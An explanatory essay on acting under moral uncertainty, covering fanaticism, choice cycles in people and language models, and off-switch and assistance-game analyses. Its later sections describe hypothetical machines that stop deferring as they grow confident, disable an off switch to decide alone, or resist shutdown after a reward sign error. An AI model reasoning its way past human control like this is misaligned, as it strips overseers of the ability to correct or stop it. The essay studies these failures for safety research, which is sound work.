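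If we treat Welfare and Rights as axiologies, one judgement can be enough to fix k. Suppose the regulator, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, judges Run and Close equally good overall. Then 60 = 40k, so k is 1.5. Retrofit scores 84 and the other two score 60, so she must rank Retrofit above both. If no two options tie, she can look for a lottery between two of them that is as good as the third.

The theorem gives meaning to otherwise obscure claims. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener remarks that we would not understand someone who said that saving Edward was 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte unless he explained the number. Comparisons between two axiologies need explanation even more.

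MacAskill and colleagues object that this kind of account gets the order of explanation wrong. Suppose Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Singer's view of our duties to the poor and 0.8 in common-sense views. They think she should give because so much more is at stake if Singer is right, whereas on this account we would first judge that she should give and then infer the stakes. The regulator has a practical version of this problem, since she wanted a scale to reach an overall judgement about the plant. She could still make overall judgements about easier cases and apply the resulting k to this one.

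The assumptions also exclude some rival rules. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash bargaining rule violates independence, so a defender of bargaining will reject the second assumption. Completeness excludes axiologies that leave some options unranked against each other. The basic theorem also takes the credences as given, although we can infer only each credence multiplied by its scale from a single overall ranking. For example, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 with k at 1.5 give the same ranking as credences of 0.5 and 0.5 with k at 1. Riedener's thesis, *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty* (2015), extends the theorem to axiologies that are not fully comparable and does not take the credences as given.

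### A small credence in enormous stakes

Even with an agreed scale, one system can dominate the rest. Suppose the regulator gives a credence of 0.01 to Posterity, a system under which operating any chlorine plant is a monstrous wrong to future generations. Run and Retrofit each score −1,000,000 under Posterity, and Close scores 0. Her other credences fall proportionally, to 0.594 and 0.396.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | Variance voting |
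|---|---|---|
| Run | −9,940.6 | 0.03 |
| Retrofit | −9,928.7 | 0.33 |
| Close | 39.6 | −0.36 |

Close now has the highest expected choiceworthiness, although she is 99 per cent sure that Posterity is wrong. Philosophers call this dominance by an improbable theory fanaticism. Retrofit would rank first again only if her credence in Posterity fell below about 1 in 31,000.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. There is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left room, and one person has collapsed in the right room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that favours the left room by one point, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory of duties that favours the right room by 9,000 points. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness,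 it goes right. If the credences represent public support for each theory, the robot has acted against the theory that 99 per cent of the public supports. The paper defines fanaticism formally and proves that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree.

Factual uncertainty raises a similar difficulty. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility outweighed everything else in the decision until calculations showed otherwise. Nobody would have responded to Teller by giving the end of the world less weight. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that fanaticism is a general problem for decision theory, and that whatever solves it for facts will probably solve it for values. The two cases differ in ways that matter to the regulator. Physicists could lower Teller's probability by calculating, but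 moral arguments rarely lower a credence to one in a million. On the other hand, the deaths Teller feared were on the same scale as any other deaths, whereas Posterity's million depends on a disputed exchange rate.

### What the ways out cost

The regulator could accept the result and close the plant. If the million is a fair estimate on a genuine common scale, a 1 per cent chance of such a great wrong is a serious matter, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is objectionable. But accepting fanaticism also means endorsing the choice of Heiyau, whom they describe. She is almost certain that insects feel nothing, but she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time.

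Variance voting keeps Retrofit because it ignores the size of Posterity's numbers. It would give the same result if Posterity scored Run and Retrofit at −1 instead of −1,000,000. That is reasonable if the systems share no scale, but if they do, she would discard the size of those scores, which was the reason to worry about Posterity.

Bounding every system's scores has a similar effect. If no score can fall below −200, Retrofit wins with 69.3. But a bound tight enough to restrain Posterity gives a disaster at the bound the same score as one a thousand times worse. MacAskill and colleagues add that bounded theories lead to bizarre advice near the bound and make the value of a choice depend on past events.

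An extreme score need not dominate under Nash bargaining, because the rule needs no common scale. If each system's disagreement point is its worst score, the solution is a lottery with about a 97 per cent chance of Retrofit and a 3 per cent chance of Close, whether Posterity's score is minus a million or minus a billion. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that an unlikely theory can still win with some disagreement points. If failure to agree would cause a leak that scored −100,000 on Welfare and Rights, but only one point worse than Run on Posterity, the likelier systems would have so much to lose that the solution would be Close.

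Ross suggested that a person should not have more than an infinitesimal credence in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is overconfident, since philosophers such as Kant seem to have held absolutist views. Ignoring every system with a credence below, say, 0.001 does not require such confidence, but the result depends on how finely the systems are divided. If Posterity's 1 per cent credence were split equally among twenty slightly different versions, each would have a credence of 0.0005 and all of them would be ignored.

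Szabo and colleagues propose trimming the scores rather than the list of systems. One of their rules discards the extreme scores at both ends before averaging. If she discards 5 per cent of her credence at each end, Retrofit wins with about 72. But if her credence in Posterity were 0.06, part of its score would survive the trimming and Close would win. Their other rule chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted median score, and they prove that it is not fanatical at all. Its drawback is that whenever one system has more than half her credence, the median is that system's score. Under this rule she would choose Run, even if Rights scored it at minus a million. Both rules still need a common scale.

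Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report an objection from Nick Beckstead that applies to all the responses that limit an unlikely system's influence. He argues that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism is "timid", meaning that at some point it rules out accepting a tiny reduction in the probability of a good outcome, however much better the outcome would become.

### Systems that only rank or only forbid

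Some systems have no distances to rescale. The regulator might be tempted to combine the systems that have scores first, and then let the result vote against the ones that only rank. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can go wrong. Suppose she has these credences:

- 4/9 in a system that only ranks the options Run, Retrofit, Close
- 2/9 in a system that scores them 20, 10 and 0
- 3/9 in a system, on the same scale, that scores them 0, 10 and 20

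Together, the two scored systems favour Close and have 5/9 of her credence, so Close wins. If she then rejects the second system entirely, the first system has 4/7 of her credence and Run wins, even though the system she rejected ranks Run first.

They therefore tentatively recommend that the decision-maker combine all the systems in a single step. She gives the options Borda scores under each system that only ranks them, rescales so that these scores and those of the other systems have equal variance, and then takes the average. Systems that share a scale must be rescaled by the same factor, or the differences in stakes between them would disappear.

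We can treat an absolute prohibition in the same way. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in a theory on which lying is always wrong. If we score the lie at minus infinity on that theory, any nonzero credence in the theory rules out lying. But he should also have some credence that letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and some that each option is infinitely right. The expected choiceworthiness of both options is then undefined, so he cannot simply accept the fanatical result. If we treat the prohibition as only a ranking of options, it has no infinite score and no longer dominates. At the plant, treating Posterity as only a ranking gives the same results as variance voting in the table. An absolutist may object that this omits her main claim, that no number of lives could justify the lie.

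MacAskill and colleagues also consider keeping that claim by scoring options with pairs of numbers, where the second number matters only if the first ones tie. For the absolutist, lies affect the first number and lives the second. In one version of utilitarianism, a life has the same weight as it does for the absolutist, so utilitarian scores go in second place and the prohibition on lying always wins. In another version, a lie has the same weight as it does for her, so the scores go in first place and ten lives easily outweigh a lie. Doug should lie if his credence in the second version is at least about a hundredth of his credence in absolutism. This gives the intuitive answer, but only because a small credence in one way of setting the scale outweighs a small credence in absolutism. The version of utilitarianism he finds more plausible, which has nearly all of his credence, makes no difference.

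## What do contradictory choices reveal about the values behind them?

The rules for combining value systems assume that the regulator already has a set of value systems and a credence in each. An observer trying to learn her values usually has only her choices to go on, and these may contradict one another. Suppose a new colleague reads the regulator's old files and finds that she ran one plant rather than refit it, refitted a similar one rather than close it, and closed a third rather than run it. She may have been careless on one of those days, followed different values on different days, or cared about something that no single file records.

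### One score and some noise

The standard approach assumes carelessness. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every option has one score θ, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If Run scores 2, Retrofit 1 and Close 0, the regulator chooses Run over Retrofit with probability 0.73 and Run over Close with probability 0.88. We can picture her adding a random error to each score whenever she compares two options, then choosing the option with the higher total. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Choice theorists call this a random utility model.

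With these scores, if she answers each of the three questions once, her answers will form a cycle about one time in eight, so the colleague can infer little from a single cycle in the files. But if she answered each question a thousand times, her most common answer to each would almost certainly agree with the scores.

Developers use much the same formula to train language models on people's comparisons of two responses. They usually multiply the gap between the responses' scores by a fixed number, the sensitivity, which determines how reliably the higher-scoring response wins. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets the sensitivity vary, because people hold some preferences more strongly than others. This can explain why some comparisons produce more erratic answers, but not why a cycle would persist, since the higher-scoring response still wins more than half the time whatever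 the sensitivity.

A single noisy ranking has to satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

This holds because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. If the regulator follows each of the divided board's three rankings a third of the time, she chooses Run over Retrofit two thirds of the time, and Retrofit over Close equally often. With one noisy ranking, she would have to choose Run over Close at least two thirds of the time, but she does so only a third of the time. Adding noise would move all three probabilities towards a half without removing the cycle.

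A mixture of rankings can't explain every pattern of choices either, because its choice probabilities must satisfy the same constraints as credences over rankings. If she chose Run over Retrofit, Retrofit over Close, and Close over Run, each nine times out of ten, no mixture of consistent rankings could explain her choices.

### Language models with several rankings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one noisy ranking can explain how language models choose. It used seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. In four tasks, each model repeatedly compared every pair among 50 items. Two tasks required judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving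 cars. The other two tasks had factual answers. In one, the models chose which of two American cities has more people, and in the other, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

A model's answers can look inconsistent just because it favours whichever option comes first or reacts to the wording. The researchers therefore used four versions of each prompt, presented every pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters. They then measured the answers' average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity across all trios of items. Because any finite sample will show some shortfall by chance, they also fitted a single noisy ranking to each model's answers, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was larger than chance could plausibly produce.

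In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and order. The excess shortfall remained, so neither wording nor order can fully explain it. They did not run a separate test for each pair of labels. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. The smallest effects are statistically detectable but make little practical difference.

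To explain the pattern, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In this model, each answer comes about in two steps. The language model first draws a ranking at random, according to the rankings' weights. It then either tosses a fair coin, with a probability α that depends on the ranking, or follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that ranking's scores:

P(A over B) = Σ weight(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × P(A over B on ranking k)]

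They summarise the weights by an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ weight × ln weight). Two rankings with equal weights give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because the second ranking hardly matters. These are the results, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure converged poorly:

| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
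| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human answers | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human answers to the Moral Machine divide into three rankings. The main one, with a weight of 59 per cent, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, favours law-abiding people of high status over children and pregnant women, and the third has the remaining 15 per cent. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the main human one, with a correlation of 0.68, but does not correlate with the smallest. The human answers came from many people, so their effective number of rankings, 2.57, may only reflect disagreement between them. The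 figures for the language models describe repeated answers from a single system.

### How much the rankings explain

A model can produce several rankings without holding several values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although it is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. City size is a matter of fact, so these rankings are not evidence of different values. They think the rankings in the moral task do reflect different values, but they used the same method for both tasks and have no independent check, such as evidence from the models' reasoning or internal activations.

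A mixture of rankings, at least as this model represents it, also leaves some of the pattern unexplained, so something else must be involved. Gemma 4 has only one ranking on the Moral Machine, yet its answers there failed the test for a single noisy ranking. OLMo 3's answers about half-lives also failed, with one of the larger shortfalls in the study.

The highest numbers are also uncertain because the model allows at most five rankings, so 4.89 is close to the maximum. On artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but five less well.

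The best evidence for the mixture comes from prediction. The researchers hid all the answers about some pairs, fitted the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. The mixture usually did as well as the single ranking or better, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine, which suggests that it isn't merely fitting noise. The researchers attribute the small gains on jokes and cities to answers that were close to a single ranking, but five of the seven models had more than one ranking on jokes, and four clearly did on cities.

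They name two other possible causes of cycles but do not model them. Errors in related comparisons may be correlated, which can look like a mixture of rankings. Or a chooser may compare options on several dimensions. For example, the academic with three job offers could always choose the offer with the higher rank unless the difference in pay is large. She would then give the same cyclic answers every time, and no mixture of consistent rankings could reproduce them.

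### Values that disappear from single cases

Even someone with stable values may give misleading answers if the questions are too narrow. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who helps design an automated rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, by saying what it should do in particular cases. She has several priorities and treats all of them as authoritative. Each priority is a complete and transitive ranking of whole rules, weighted by its importance.

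Bradley-Terry and similar models are provably a special case in which each priority can be applied to one case without considering how the rule treats the others, and the person is never undecided. Many ordinary ideas of fairness don't meet the first condition.

Their simplest example can be applied to the regulator. She has one emergency shelter grant to give this year and another next year, and two villages, North and South, could use them. Her main priority, with a weight of 0.9, is that each village should get one grant. She also gives a weight of 0.1 to favouring North, where her family lives.

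A woman is asked which of two villages, North or South, should get this year's grant. Her main priority is for each village to get one grant over two years, so her best answer depends on which village gets next year's. She considers the two possibilities equally likely, so this priority favors neither village, and she answers "North" because it is her family's village. She gives the same answer about next year. A learner that relies on these answers will give both grants to North, which scores 0.1 by her own weights, whereas one grant each would score 0.95.

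More questions of this kind would not reveal how much weight the regulator gives the hidden priority, because Flanigan and Si prove that her answers are consistent with any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The proof assumes that she treats all possible ways of handling the other cases alike. A real regulator might instead guess what the rule would do next year, or refuse to answer until someone told her.

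A priority that only partly disappears can also mislead the learner. If she wants North to get slightly more than half of the money, the model represents her as leaning towards North in both years, and the learner again concludes that North should get everything. In some cases such priorities make a person's answers cyclic. A cycle in the regulator's files may therefore reflect a consistent view about how the regulator should treat plants as a group.

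### Torn or indifferent

Bradley-Terry's other assumption is that people can always choose. Flanigan and Si drop it by adding up the support for each option separately. Each priority supports the option it favours by its weight times the size of the difference between the options on that priority. If the combined support for both options is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the combined support is large enough but the gap between the two options' support is less than a certain fraction of it, she is in conflict.

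In the plant example, dividing the scores by 100 gives Run a support of 0.6 from Welfare and Close a support of 0.4 from Rights. The total is 1 and the difference is 0.2, so she is in conflict if she needs a difference of at least a quarter of the total to decide. If she were choosing between two colours for the fence, both supports would be close to zero and she would be indifferent. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so its output doesn't show whether a small difference comes from two strong supports or two weak ones.

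In 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, participants each talked through three choices. Flanigan and Si found at least one sign of indecision in 18 of the interviews, and signs on two or more of the choices in eight. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count includes milder signs such as hedging, so it doesn't show that 18 people were seriously torn.

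To find out what forcing an answer does, they simulated 40 people with different weights on five priorities. A learner asked each one to choose between candidates, picking the questions it expected to be most informative. When the simulated people were undecided, they either tossed a coin, followed their most important priority that favoured one side, or chose the candidate more like themselves. The learner did not know this and assumed the usual Bradley-Terry noise. The table shows how much value its choices then lost, as a percentage of the range between the best and worst choice available:

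| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate more like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, although the learned weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. A designer who only wants good typical decisions could accept this, but a designer who wants to know what people care about, or who worries about rare cases, has more reason to avoid forced answers.

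Letting people say they were undecided helped a great deal. In one setting, with both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, out of a maximum of 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. The error was still 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 when simulated people were forced to choose and answered exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03 per cent with reports of indecision, compared with 1.2 per cent for the ideal forced answers and 1.8 per cent for the learner that discarded undecided answers.

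In the plant example, an undecided answer can narrow down the weights more than a choice does. Let w be the weight of Welfare and 1 − w the weight of Rights. If we ignore noise and the regulator is forced to choose, we learn from a choice of Run over Close only that w is above 0.5. If the regulator reports a conflict instead, the weights must differ by less than 0.25, so w lies between 0.375 and 0.625.

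It made almost no difference whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or simply reported that they were undecided. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most questions, the ideal forced answers worked better, but real people are unlikely to give such answers to questions they can't decide.

These gains come from simulated people whose reports of indecision matched the learner's model. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" to save effort, and that the benefit could be smaller if the learner did not choose its own questions. They suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to learn the weights. That would at least reveal the regulator's wish to give each village a grant, although questions about single grants still could not measure the weight of that wish.

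### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

Each of these methods assumes something about how values lead to choices. Bradley-Terry assumes that people make only random errors, and the mixture model assumes that a chooser switches between rankings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to justify such an assumption.

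"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides a person into two parts: a reward function, which describes what she values, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if he could predict what she would do in every situation, he couldn't tell which reward function is hers, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

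If the regulator runs every plant she inspects, she may value total benefit and pursue it competently. She may instead hate total benefit but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. She may value nothing and run plants out of habit. Or she may value doing exactly what she does, in which case she is perfectly rational.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the data equally well, does not help determine what the regulator values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. The version of the regulator who wants the opposite and always fails is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner. The versions in which she values nothing, or values whatever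 she does, are close to the simplest possible, because the program needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

The sensible explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how somebody plans would have to include the size of such effects and the reasons for them. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments that such an account is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they state this claim as a conjecture. Their formal results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition.

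People nevertheless interpret one another all the time and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We rely on one when we call DeepSeek's rankings of Denver mistakes, because we assume they were meant to reflect the city's actual population, which we can check in the census. We have no similar reference for which pedestrian to spare, so we have to make a value judgement ourselves to call one ranking of pedestrians a value and another an error.

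### Turning contradictory values into one function

Armstrong later proposed some assumptions of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda, in which an AI system does most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, but people must build in the right assumptions and a method of combining the results.

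Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models. Someone who thinks "I wish I were rich rather than poor" compares two situations that differ in one respect, which he calls a partial preference. We choose to treat the thought as a preference, since nothing in her behaviour forces us to. The system would work out how she would answer short hypothetical questions, avoiding any that would put her in an unusual state of mind or create the preference they were meant to detect.

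The system would then weight each preference and add them up. Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. She contradicts herself only if we read each desire as a complete ranking. The weighted sum may favour eating bacon occasionally. She may also have preferences about her preferences. If she would rather not care about being slim, the system reduces the weight of that preference, but never below zero, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

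Often a person has no view yet. For example, she may never have thought about liposuction, and may come to oppose it if she first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, or accept it if she first hears it described as a way for efficient people to save time. Armstrong would average over the views she might form, counting only futures in which the system does not steer her. He leaves open how to define those futures, which is a central problem.

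He wants a single utility function partly because he expects it to stay more stable than other kinds of preference when an AI system modifies itself. He admits that the method involves many arbitrary choices, and aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. That aim is sensible for choices about bacon, where almost any compromise will do, but harder to accept for judgements like those about populations, where the weights would determine which of the four conditions is violated.

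A single function also doesn't distinguish between a user who is torn between two options and one who is indifferent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that using utility functions neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Armstrong could reply that a machine has to act even when its user is torn, but the function still wouldn't show that the user was torn.

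Armstrong himself points out a problem with averaging. Suppose a person will eventually give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The system assigns it 5, which she will never agree with. If she also wants the system's function to match her future values, it has a reason to manipulate her so that her values come to match the function. Some people would also reject any function simply because a machine attributed it to them. Armstrong isn't sure how to deal with them, but he suggests that if their objection is equally strong whatever the function is, the system may as well ignore it.

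## How does an artificial agent act when it is unsure which values to serve?

Armstrong's method would work out a person's values and give the machine a finished utility function. An assistance game instead leaves the machine uncertain. The person and the machine share the person's utility function, but only she knows it. The machine tries to maximise it while learning about it from her actions.

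Suppose the regulator lets a machine control the plant's output. The machine is considering a night shift but doesn't know how much she minds the extra danger to the neighbours. It puts the probability at 0.6 that the shift is worth +10 by her values and at 0.4 that it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. The machine can start the shift and prevent her from stopping it, switch itself off, or propose the shift and let her decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed this kind of choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

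- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she allows the shift when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The extra 4 points are the value of the information in her decision, so the machine has a reason to keep its off switch working even if nobody has programmed it to obey.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the shift is good or bad. Then

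deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting without her only if *e* is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, so the machine should go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is the same.

### Deference fades as the machine learns

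The limit of 0.4 is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it starts the shift. With equal stakes on both sides, a machine that is inclined to act should defer only if the person is less likely to err than it is. As it learns her values, she has to become more reliable to keep control:

| Probability that the shift is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who never errs | Defers only if *e* is below |
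|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

A machine that is certain of her values gains nothing by asking her, and if she ever errs, it loses by asking.

Sometimes we want a machine not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person gives imperfect orders, a machine that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does better on average than one that follows every order. In their simulations, the machine obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. She has no reason to object to this if the machine's model of her is right.

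A machine can cause problems when it is confident and wrong about what a person values. Milli and colleagues found that a machine obeys too little when its model leaves out something the person cares about. If the plant's machine had no way to represent the neighbours' consent, it could only interpret the regulator's orders to protect that consent as mistakes. Irrelevant extra features make a machine obey more than necessary, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes worse cases in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the formal framework behind assistance games. If a programmer gets one sign wrong in the machine's reward function, the machine can resist shutdown, and further learning won't bring its estimate to the true value.

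Deference can also fail when the machine has another way to learn the regulator's values. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5. But if her old files would reveal her values exactly, the machine could disable the switch, read the files and make the decision itself, which is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information.

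Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine permanently uncertain. In the same paper, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating its uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that guarantee that an assistance-game machine respects shutdown requests. One is that the machine knows everything the person has observed. Another is that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, a condition few real supervisors would meet.

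### A best estimate is not enough

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues strengthened the foundations of the assistance game, extending results from *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the person's message is a record of her choices. The machine uses it to estimate her utility function and proposes a change to the status quo. It can then make the change, do nothing or defer to her.

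If a person never errs, a machine provably never gains by avoiding her supervision. If she sometimes errs, the machine defers to her only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility function, and even then only in some cases.

In the night shift example, a machine that stores only its best estimate treats the shift as worth exactly 2. If the regulator errs one time in ten, the machine calculates a 90% chance that she will approve the shift, which makes deferring worth 1.8, so it goes ahead without her. A machine that accounts for both possibilities calculates that deferring is worth 5. In 1,000 simulated games, the machine with only a point estimate never deferred, while those that approximated the whole distribution often did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate people's utilities with neural networks that give only point predictions.

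Maximising expected choiceworthiness is also limited because the averaged scores don't show how much the regulator would gain by finding out which system is correct. A machine given only the averages can't determine when to ask.

The result depends on a few other assumptions. If asking is penalised, a machine without uncertainty will avoid consulting even a perfect supervisor, so Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep control not to penalise questions. They also prove that the person has no incentive to lie, because the machine is trying to maximise her utility. But they accept a criticism that the guarantees can fail if the person and the machine have different beliefs about the facts, and leave that problem for later work.

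### When the person has no single utility function

So far, the regulator has had a single utility function, and her decision could be wrong because she could be wrong about that function. If she cares about both Welfare and Rights and has no fixed rate for trading one off against the other, there may be no correct answer.

Benavoli and colleagues model what happens when someone forces her to choose anyway. In their model, each time she chooses, she combines her two utility functions using a weight that varies around an average. If her weight for Welfare is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, it will be above 0.5 three quarters of the time, and she will then pick Run over Close. But she always picks Retrofit over Patch, because Retrofit scores higher on both utility functions.

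A machine that assumes she has one utility function will treat some of her choices as mistakes, mostly when her values conflict. If it assigns an error rate of 0.25 to her choices between Run and Close, in a case like the night shift it will stop deferring to her once it is more than 75 per cent sure that it should act. She may therefore lose control over the decisions she finds hardest, although she has done nothing irrational. Developers create this problem whenever they train a language model on forced choices between two answers.

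The proposed remedy lets people say that two options are incomparable and has the machine learn several utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on all her utility functions.

This guarantee does not always stop the machine from acting without asking the regulator. Suppose the plant is running and the machine is considering closing it. If the machine defers, the regulator will not find Close better than Run, so the plant keeps running. But neither Run nor Close dominates the other, so the comparison does not rule out closing the plant without asking her. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine takes no action when it is undecided. This protects her authority, but it is an additional rule and favours whatever is already happening.

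### Obedience that does not depend on doubt

An agent can defer to people for reasons other than uncertainty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a machine to a doctor who is confident that her patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. If he refuses, she is expected to respect his decision because it is his to make, not slip the drug in with his other medicine. ARCHES also warns that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors.

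Benavoli and colleagues want shutdown commands to have this kind of authority. Giving the machine points for obeying can't provide it. If obeying is worth 1,000 points and a night's output is worth 10, the machine gains by evading a shutdown that would prevent more than 100 nights of work. Any finite reward fails if there is enough work to do. An infinite reward fails too, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the machine's total would be the same after a good night's work as after a bad one.

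Their solution is to score each option with a pair of numbers, much as MacAskill and colleagues did to represent an absolute prohibition. The first records whether the machine obeys the current command, and the second, which only breaks ties, records how well it does its task. This gives shutdown lexical priority. The first number has to depend on what the person has asked for, because a machine that simply preferred being off would try to bring about its own shutdown, and one that preferred being on would resist it. They recommend building this structure in, because a machine could easily learn the wrong preference from examples that don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown.

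The scheme deliberately makes the machine fanatical about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues admit that lexical priority works badly for a rule such as "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing somebody, so a machine with that rule might refuse to drive to get coffee. They think shutdown is an easier case because the command is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot stops.

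Some of the difficulty remains if the machine isn't sure that a shutdown command will reach it. Even a tiny improvement in its chance of obeying then outweighs any amount of useful work, so it might spend its time testing its receiver instead of working. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement their scheme.

### Learning to vote between moral theories

A machine may also have to act on several moral theories with no single person to consult. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With credences of 0.5 in Welfare, 0.3 in Rights and 0.2 in Livelihoods, Run leads Close by 0.2. The machine runs the plant if the required margin is 0.1 and asks for supervision if the margin is 0.3. This rule ignores the stakes because it depends only on how likely each option is to be best.

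Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, made an early attempt to train agents that take the stakes into account. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Philosophers usually compare complete options, but such an agent takes many small steps, each of which affects its later choices. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give each step a separate score under each moral theory. The score is the total value, by that theory's standard, expected from then on, given that the agent's later steps will also be compromises between theories.

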